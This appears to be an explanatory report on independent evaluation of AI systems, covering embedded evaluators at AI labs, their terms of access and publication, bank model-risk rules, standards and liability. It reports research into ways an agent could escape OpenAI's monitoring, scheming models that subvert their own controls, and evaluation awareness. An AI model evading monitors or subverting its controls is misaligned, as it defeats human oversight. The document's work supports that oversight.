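Developers have responded most clearly to specific faults in their own controls, which engineers can reproduce, fix and retest. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks looking for ways an agent could escape OpenAI's internal monitoring as it stood on 21 July 2026. They found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected live systems, though METR hasn't verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. The researchers also found that nobody was monitoring reinforcement learning runs when their work began. OpenAI says it now monitors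 every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

Objections to a company's reasoning had smaller effects. After METR's first review, Anthropic corrected and clarified its report but kept its conclusion and kept its models in use. In May, METR found the evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion, so the finding gave Anthropic a reason to improve its next report but not to restrict Opus 4.6. Opus 4 was already on the market at the time of the October review, and Opus 4.6 at the time of the May review, so neither review could have affected the decision to release the model.

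Anthropic had written down its threshold for research acceleration in advance, so once METR published an estimate close to two, the company could hardly avoid addressing whether it had reached that threshold. It also had to answer to investors. By contrast, New York's Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied. The city will probably not take action against employers that publish nothing.

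## Payment, access and the right to publish

The supplier of the referral assistant would prefer that customers not learn how badly the product handles letters dictated in a second language. It could have kept this from them by hiring a less thorough validator, refusing to allow tests on such letters, or keeping the report private. Assessors of the largest AI developers face the same pressures, and in late 2026 several of these assessors published the terms they had negotiated.

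### Choosing and paying the assessor

If the supplier pays, a validator who writes a harsh report risks losing future work. Frequent updates make this worse. If the supplier changes the underlying model four times a year and pays for a new validation each time, a validator who writes a harsh report in January risks losing three more fees that year.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, generally asks the companies it works for to pay a fair market price. It wants evaluation to become an established industry, and sees fees as the right arrangement until something better is practical. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) also commits Apollo to refuse payment that depends on the outcome, take no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and remove anyone with a financial interest in a company from work on that company.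 These rules stop a client from buying a particular result, but the client can still hire a different evaluator.

METR relies on donors and some government money instead of fees, and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. Donors may lose interest or have strong views of their own about AI, but a company can't cut METR's income in response to a bad report. The company could still withdraw METR's access to its models, along with free use that METR describes as significant.

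Donors are unlikely to pay for a validation of one hospital's referral software. The supplier could instead pay a fixed fee to a group of hospitals, which would choose the validator. In Gujarat, a similar common pool was part of a package of changes under which auditors became more honest. But someone would have to run the pool, and if it assigned validators by lot, some would know little about referral letters.

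A company that pays nothing may still influence who does the work. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve each member of the team that Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, sends to OpenAI's offices, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. That is reasonable for people who will see trade secrets, but a company could use the same power to keep out a critic. Assessors could discourage this by publishing how many people the company turned away.

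### Deciding what the assessor sees

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. A misaligned model could do serious harm while its developer is using it internally, long before release. Some risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every agent it runs. The third reason is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Apollo adds that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the problem behind a recent incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development.

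As a remedy, Apollo proposes embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the same access inside the company as its staff. Apollo wants to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the argument. But its point about procedures is hard to dispute, because nobody can inspect a company's monitoring just by sending questions to its model.

How much access a validator needs depends on the claim. To estimate an upper limit on the referral assistant's miss rate, the validator needs the version on sale, fresh letters and a good answer key. To check a claim that the supplier never trained the assistant on this hospital's letters, the validator would need the training records. More access doesn't guarantee more findings, since some tools that relied on it made AI auditors worse at finding planted faults.

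Access also makes the assessor a target for thieves. In an update on its security, METR (2026) described two incidents. In March, attackers stole a key to public AI models and ran up a large bill in credits. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody got any sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

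If assessors work on the company's premises, the company's secrets can stay on its own machines, but the assessors have less privacy. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that assessors need to protect test questions the company hasn't seen. An assessor who runs hidden tests on the company's computers may reveal them and have to write new ones for the next model. The company could agree not to inspect the assessor's files, but the assessor would need some way to verify this.

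### Stopping or editing the report

The strongest control a company can have over publication is a veto. In at least one earlier METR review, the company had a full veto and could have suppressed the entire report.

A veto makes even the published reports less informative. If the assistant's miss rate is exactly at the tolerance, it has a 5 per cent chance of handling 3,000 urgent letters without a miss. A supplier that commissions this test at ten hospitals and can suppress any report has a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one clean result to advertise. To avoid suspicion that they have hidden failures, suppliers could register each assessment publicly before it starts, as medical researchers do with clinical trials.

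Redaction is easier to justify. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. But a company can cite the same reasons to remove embarrassing information.

One safeguard is to let the assessor describe the effect of the redactions. For its November reviews of Anthropic, METR had the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. Readers then at least know when they are relying on METR's judgement. For its spring report on four companies, METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public information it could disclose. This lets a company correct errors, but it also lets the company control much of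 the evidence before the public report exists.

Delay can also be reasonable, for example if a report describes a security hole that the company needs time to close. But people keep using the product in the meantime. If the hospital's assistant kept sorting second-language letters during a three-month delay, it would misfile about two additional urgent patients. The right to request a delay should therefore have a fixed limit, and should not stop the validator from warning the hospital privately.

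### Proposed minimum terms

In September 2026, after the leaders of several AI companies had called for embedded evaluators, more than 100 people signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It sets out five conditions:

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies don't own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings.
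2. Each company admits several evaluators with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company has a limited time to make redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
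4. Companies don't retaliate against unflattering findings, for example with lawsuits, and evaluators have funding that would survive such findings.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. Data belonging to customers and other third parties can be an exception.

The first condition allows a flat fee, so both Apollo's and METR's funding models could satisfy it. The rule about other business may exclude more assessors. For example, Anthropic also has the consulting company Accenture working as an evaluator, and readers of Accenture's findings would want to know what other business the two companies do together.

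The fourth condition is probably the hardest to meet. A company that promises not to sue an evaluator can still quietly decline to invite it back. Funding from other sources protects the evaluator's salaries, but the company can still withhold access.

Several signatories run organisations, including Transluce, that could do this work, so the letter partly serves their interests. Others, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, have less obvious reasons to favour any particular evaluator.

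The Forum also publishes AEF-1, a standard that defines minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. The letter cites it as an example of how to codify such terms and names Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters. Transluce plans to use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. If other evaluators do the same, readers could compare assessments without reading a different contract each time. However, AEF-1 can't make a company grant better terms, and the signatories say far more work is needed to make embedded evaluators effective.

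*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the nonprofit research group GovAI, recommends that evaluators examine at least the monitoring of agents inside the company, the security controls and permissions that limit those agents, and the alignment of the models. It also recommends that the work be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate concerns.

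Continuous access would make it harder for a company to behave well for a few weeks and then relax. But evaluators would work beside the same employees for months and might come to depend on their goodwill. Rotating some of the team each year might help, though new members would need time to learn the company's systems.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October 2026. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Each assessor has an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. OpenAI's protocols also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Transluce has given the fullest public account of its terms.

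| Term | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | Anthropic has committed to ongoing access | Six weeks from early December |
| Payment | None, but free use of models | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Access | Six people with employee-like access | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, with selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety-case documents |
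| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information and results on internal-only models stay private |

Anthropic's terms for METR are closer to the letter's conditions, but its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. It's unclear how narrow the redactions will be in practice. In METR's November reviews, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and used it heavily. That work began in August, so it may have started under older terms. The next few reports should show whether Anthropic now redacts less.

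OpenAI's terms fall short of the letter's in at least two ways. "Non-public information" covers almost everything an embedded evaluator would learn, which is much more than the letter's list covers. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters even more, because Apollo's main argument for embedding evaluators is that some of the worst risks arise before release. If Transluce finds that an unreleased model deceives its users, it can't publish that finding.

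Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees OpenAI. It can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for further access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. A supplier that expects its refusals to be published has a reason to refuse less often, and any hospital could copy this safeguard at little cost.

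Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI gives it more time than Transluce has. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six from Apollo that will spend four months looking for models' attempts to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. The team will examine whether training encourages such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect it in a model's reasoning. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of the work.

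OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and OpenAI's choice of partners, but argues that it doesn't fulfil Altman's pledge of 12 September. OpenAI presents the pilot as meeting a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but worries that OpenAI is retreating from the stronger promise. OpenAI and Transluce plan a broader assessment in early 2027, which will be a better test of Altman's pledge.

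### Whether embedded evaluators are a real check

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it isn't, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. As evidence that they are too close, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they audited would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

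METR says that it reduces conflicts of interest where possible and discloses the rest. Disclosure helps, but readers still have to guess how much to discount a report. METR's conduct is the best evidence against outright capture. In May, for example, it found that Anthropic had not adequately supported a claim about catastrophic risk. Conflict rules as strict as those in accounting might exclude many of the people who know enough to do this work, because the field is small. A sensible compromise would be to bar people from assessing a company if they have close personal ties to it, but let them assess others.

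The complaint about staffing is partly about how much there is to cover. METR's small team at Anthropic spent most of its eleven weeks on one question, the pace of AI research. Continuous coverage of GovAI's three areas would take many more people. METR's new funding should help it hire, but people with the right expertise may be harder to find than money.

Gyges's strongest point is about authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. A bank can't remove its supervisors, but Anthropic can end METR's access. Anthropic set out its terms a month after Gyges wrote, and they partly answer this objection because Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing its conclusions. That gives METR some influence over investors, customers and regulators, but no power to stop a release. Giving evaluators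 that power would require a law or a binding contract.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises a different objection in its title. A report that lists the interviews held and the systems opened can sound impressive without giving readers a reason to believe its conclusion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of METR's work at Anthropic that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Defenders of embedding can reply that some evidence exists only inside the company, so access is necessary even if it isn't enough. Both positions can be right, so an embedded evaluator should report what it tested and what would have changed its conclusion, as well as what it was allowed to see.

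Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks much of the talk about verification is premature. Cotra finds AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI too vague to confirm or disprove. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests may just mean that training taught the model to do well on those tests.

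Cotra therefore proposes that outsiders act more like scientists, who form hypotheses about risk, look for evidence in many ways and publish as much of it as they can. Other companies could then copy safety methods that work, outside scientists could join the debate about standards, and readers could tell competent evaluators from overly friendly ones. Cotra cites METR's report on the Hugging Face incident as an example. METR published its methods without its prompts or code, but Cotra believes a careful reader can still interpret the findings about as well as Cotra can.

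METR's heavily redacted November assessment of Anthropic did badly by that standard. Cotra's argument is strongest for information about safety methods, where disclosure is partly meant to help competitors, and weaker for training techniques that would mainly make competitors' models more capable. Some information will fit both categories, and the company currently decides how to classify it.

The objection doesn't apply to every AI system. Verification is already practical for a claim like "at most 1 in 1,000 urgent referrals marked routine", which is precise and which the validator has an established way to test. Cotra's case is persuasive for claims that a frontier model won't escape human control, and readers should be suspicious of a confident verdict on such claims from an embedded evaluator.

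METR has said that it never meant to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight. Transluce says that embedded assessments can't replace other forms of public transparency and accountability. A company that cites a report from either group as proof that its model is safe is claiming more than the evaluators do.

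## Professional standards, qualifications and law

In most places, a hospital can hire anyone to validate an AI referral assistant. The validator needs no licence, and its duties come mainly from the contract. Banks have had official guidance on validation since 2011, so their experience is the best evidence of what such guidance can achieve.

### What US regulators ask of banks

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and OCC, joined by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), replaced the 2011 guidance. The new text sets no enforceable standards, and the regulators promise not to criticise a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

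The law firm Davis Polk calls this a deliberate change, because examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as legally binding. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, had concluded that the old guidance was legally a rule, according to the American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. An examiner who finds an unvalidated loan model now has to explain why the lack of validation is unlawful or dangerous, rather than simply cite the guidance.

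The regulators still describe validation in some detail. It has three parts, which would apply to the referral assistant as follows:

- **Conceptual soundness.** The validator reviews the design, assumptions, data and developers' tests. For the assistant, this would include asking whether it can read a blood result in a table.
- **Outcomes analysis.** The validator compares the model's outputs with what happened, such as which patients turned out to have cancer.
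- **Ongoing monitoring.** The bank checks whether changes in its customers, products or data have made the model less reliable.

A bank normally validates a model before first using it. If the bank can't wait, the regulators suggest restricting or closely watching the model's use and telling the people affected about its limitations. They apply the same principles to models bought from a vendor, even if the vendor won't disclose its code or data. The bank can still study how the model performs on its own customers, much as the hospital's validator tests a product without seeing the underlying language model.

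The regulators kept the principle of effective challenge. They add that the quality of a validation depends on its rigour, not on where the validators sit in the organisation. That is true, but an outsider can check where the validators sit much more easily than how rigorous their work was.

The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agency had already clarified in 2025 that its guidance did not require annual validation for smaller banks.

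### The gap for generative AI

The regulators left generative AI and AI agents out of the guidance because these technologies are "novel and rapidly evolving", but other AI models remain covered. For example, the guidance applies to a conventional machine-learning model that a bank uses to score loan applicants. It would stop applying if the bank replaced that model with a language model that reads the application and recommends a decision, although the new system would probably be harder to validate. The regulators tell banks to rely on their general risk management for anything left out.

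The piece in American Banker argues that the regulators were right to stop applying the old framework to language models, because it fitted them badly and was slowing sensible uses. But it criticises the regulators for not replacing the framework. It predicts that examiners will still ask how a bank tests such systems and who challenges the results, which would hold banks to an unwritten standard.

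The gap matters more as banks give these systems more important work. The OCC expects that banks may use generative AI and agents more for "material financial decisions" (quoted in Goodwin, *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon*, 2026). Its report also lists validation among the unsolved difficulties.

In April the three agencies promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". Agencies use such requests to gather evidence from the industry, and they impose no duties. In June the request was still only planned, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, which also reported that regulators were questioning banks privately. The agencies do not appear to have issued the request since.

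On 4 November the OCC published its own framework to help its examiners assess "super intelligence", a term it adopted from a September executive order and now uses for AI in general. The framework applies mostly to generative AI and agents, which the April guidance left out (OCC, 2026). Uses with more serious consequences may warrant more independent validation, closer human oversight and tighter limits on what an agent can do alone.

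The OCC bases the level of risk more on what could go wrong and how much authority the system has than on how advanced it is. A simple rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By the same reasoning, the version of the referral assistant that cancels and books appointments needs more scrutiny than the version that only labels letters, even if both use the same language model.

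The framework sets no enforceable requirements either. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes how banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of validation to systems that give varying answers or that a supplier updates continuously. Given this flexibility, a bank might validate again after every update or decide that frequent updates make full validation impractical. Banks may also monitor rare events that could cause serious harm, in addition to average performance, which is sensible for any system that seldom fails.

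State regulators supervise about 79 per cent of US banks. In September their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Many of these banks are presumably too small to be the main audience for the federal guidance, so the state material may affect them more.

### How Britain differs

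The Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, kept generative AI within its general framework. Its *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), usually known as SS1/23, took effect in May 2024. It covers banks, building societies and some investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models.

| | United States, 2026 | United Kingdom, SS1/23 |
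| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs that count as a model's | Quantitative estimates | Quantitative or qualitative outputs |
| Generative AI | Excluded | No exclusion |
| Complex rule-based systems | Excluded | Firms should consider applying the relevant parts |
| Validators' independence | Enough to stay objective | No part in development and no stake in approval |
| If a bank falls short | No criticism for that alone | The bank plans repairs and reports progress to its board |

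The first row matters because a language model that summarises customers' complaints produces text rather than an estimate. Such a model would fit the US definition poorly even without the exclusion, but the British definition can include it.

SS1/23 sets out the Prudential Regulation Authority's expectations and is not a statute, but banks assess themselves against it at least once a year, and a named senior manager is responsible for fixing any shortcomings. The regulator doesn't routinely collect these assessments but can ask for them. According to Lagan, in *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*, a change in April 2026 extended SS1/23 to models used in stress tests.

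A broad definition can still be hard to apply. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record members discussing how SS1/23 applies to the parts of a generative system, including prompts and the software that retrieves documents for the model. If the supplier rewrites the referral assistant's instructions but keeps the same language model, someone has to decide whether the result is a new model that needs validating. The hospital should treat it as one, because changed instructions can change which patients the assistant misses.

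In three meetings covered by the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), banks praised the British approach for leaving them room to innovate within clear limits. They were speaking to their own regulator, though, and a framework that firms like could also be too lenient. There is no evidence yet on whether British banks catch more faults in their AI systems than American banks do.

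### What an ISO certificate covers

Outside banking, an organisation such as a hospital is more likely to encounter ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. Suppliers can be certified by showing that they have a management system for AI, with policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and a process for correcting problems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify these management systems.

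Neither standard sets a maximum failure rate for a product. The referral assistant's supplier could hold a valid certificate while its product misses 1 urgent letter in 50, as long as the company has the required processes and follows them. A certifier accredited under ISO/IEC 42006 gives the hospital more reason to trust the certificate, but the certificate covers the company's management processes, not the assistant's accuracy.

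Certification is useful for other reasons. A supplier that records its versions and investigates complaints is easier to validate and more likely to tell the hospital about an update. The hospital should treat the certificate as evidence about those practices.

Standards for testing are less settled. An ISO/IEC technical specification from 2022 describes how to measure the performance of systems that sort items into classes, such as "urgent" and "routine". It doesn't set the hospital's tolerance for errors or provide the correct labels. ISO/IEC 42119, a wider series on testing AI systems, was still in development in 2025, including its part on red teaming. NIST's documents on evaluation are also partly in draft. The accountants' standard ISAE 3000 covers how to reach and report a conclusion, but not how to test a language model.

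### Where the law requires an outside assessor

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market. Suppliers can do many of these assessments themselves. The main exceptions are some biometric systems, and also products, such as many medical devices, that already needed approval from an outside body under other laws.

The referral assistant might fall under the second exception, since EU law often treats software that informs diagnosis or treatment as a medical device. The outside body would look mainly at the supplier's quality system and technical documentation. That gives the hospital some protection, but it does not replace testing the assistant on letters from the hospital's own family doctors.

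The EU AI Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties, and August 2027 for those covering AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the first date to as late as December 2027 and the second to as late as August 2028. A buyer should therefore check which date applies before assuming that a supplier has been through the process.

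Separate duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless the model is at least as safe as a suitable comparison model or they searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers less reason to help end the shortage.

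American state laws rely more on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they use outside assessors for catastrophic risks, but doesn't require them to use any. An earlier California bill would have required annual outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York State's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, also centres on published safety plans and incident reports. But New York City's law on hiring tools requires an audit by an independent auditor.

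More duties may follow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys a growing number of state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. Until one of them becomes law, a frontier developer in the United States can mostly choose whether to let outsiders assess its systems.

The companies' pledge in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with outside evaluators is also voluntary. If OpenAI's terms for Transluce are enough to meet that pledge, companies can keep it by giving outside evaluators some involvement, without letting them publish the most important information.

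### Who is qualified to do the work

In its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* of September 2025, the UK government considered certifying assessors, certifying their methods, or accrediting their firms. It saw promise in professional certification but thought the field was not yet developed enough to support it. It planned to bring together a group that would start with a voluntary code of ethics, then work on the skills assessors need and the information they should have access to.

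ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, launched an AI audit credential in 2025 for people who already hold a recognised audit qualification. Other courses train auditors for ISO/IEC 42001. An auditor with either qualification may be well prepared to examine a supplier's records and controls, but validating the referral assistant also takes sampling theory, clinical judgement and skill at finding failures. Few people have all of these, so the hospital should ask what skills the whole team has.

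An exam also can't show whether a candidate would find a fault that nobody had described. Auditing games test this more directly. A certifying body could give each candidate several systems, some sound and some with planted faults, and count the faults found and the false alarms. It would need to replace the systems often, since candidates would share the answers.

Demand for this work is hard to judge. According to American Banker, a 2026 Deloitte report found that nearly three-quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, but only 21 per cent had a mature way of governing them. Deloitte sells advice on such problems, and a company with weak governance won't necessarily pay an outsider to confirm it. Laws, insurers and large buyers will probably create more demand than companies' own worries.

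### Whether to license validators now

One argument for licensing is that a hospital board can't easily tell a careful validator from a careless one. Both produce a report with a confidence interval, and the careless validator charges less. A licensing body could set minimum standards and remove people who break them, which would make it harder for suppliers to shop for a lenient assessor. The "auditor of auditors" proposed by Brundage and colleagues would have a similar power over accreditation.

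The main objection to licensing is that nobody knows well enough what to license. The Center for Democracy and Technology notes that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend remain very hard to build, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. In Shenoy and colleagues' experiment, auditors fully identified a planted flaw in only 17 per cent of the cases where they had the opportunity. A licence would lead buyers to believe that its holders were competent, when the evidence suggests that most would miss a subtle fault.

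Licensing could also shrink a field that is already short of people. If the rules required an accounting or IT audit qualification, they might exclude the machine-learning researchers who are best at finding new kinds of failure. And once an official method exists, firms have a reason to keep following it even after it is no longer adequate for newer models.

These objections apply less to rules about conduct. Even without knowing how to detect a scheming model, a regulator could now require everyone who sells assurance to disclose who pays them, keep a record of every test and refuse fees that depend on the result. It could then license validators for narrow tasks as reliable tests of skill appear. The first task would probably be measuring failure rates on sampled cases, because a second team can repeat the work and compare results. A general licence to declare frontier models safe should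 wait until somebody can show that licensed people are better at it than unlicensed ones.

### Who answers when a report is wrong

A validator can do everything properly and still reach the wrong conclusion, because an assistant outside the tolerance will sometimes pass a sound test by chance. Testing the wrong version, or failing to notice that the letters were near-copies of one another, would be the validator's mistake. A court would normally ask whether the work met a reasonable professional standard, which is harder to decide in a field with so few agreed standards.

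The validator's liability also depends on who relied on the report. The hospital that commissioned it can sue under its contract. A second hospital that found the report on the supplier's website usually has no contract with the validator and may have a much weaker claim. In the English case *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990), the court held that a company's auditors owed no duty of care to investors who had used its audited accounts to decide whether to buy shares. How courts will treat AI validators is largely untested, so the second hospital should ask the validator for written permission to rely on the report, or commission its own.

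In practice, most of the loss may fall on whoever uses the system. American Banker reports that courts are placing liability on the organisation that deploys the AI, while vendors' contracts cap their own liability at 12 months of fees. Suppose the hospital pays the supplier $300,000 a year and paid the validator $100,000, and each contract caps liability at that amount. If a missed cancer leads to a $2 million award against the hospital, it can recover at most $400,000 from the two firms, even if both were at fault, and must cover the other $1.6 million itself.

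Insurance may not fill the gap. Since January 2026, standard wording from the insurance data company Verisk has let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. US lawsuits related to generative AI reportedly rose by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025, according to a report by Gallagher Re and MIT, though few people used the technology in 2021.

The hospital should settle these matters before it signs. It can ask the validator to carry professional liability insurance that expressly covers AI work, and negotiate a liability cap based on the harm that missing a patient could cause instead of on the fee. Validators will charge more for accepting that risk, and some will decline, but those that accept it will have a financial reason to double-check the answer key.
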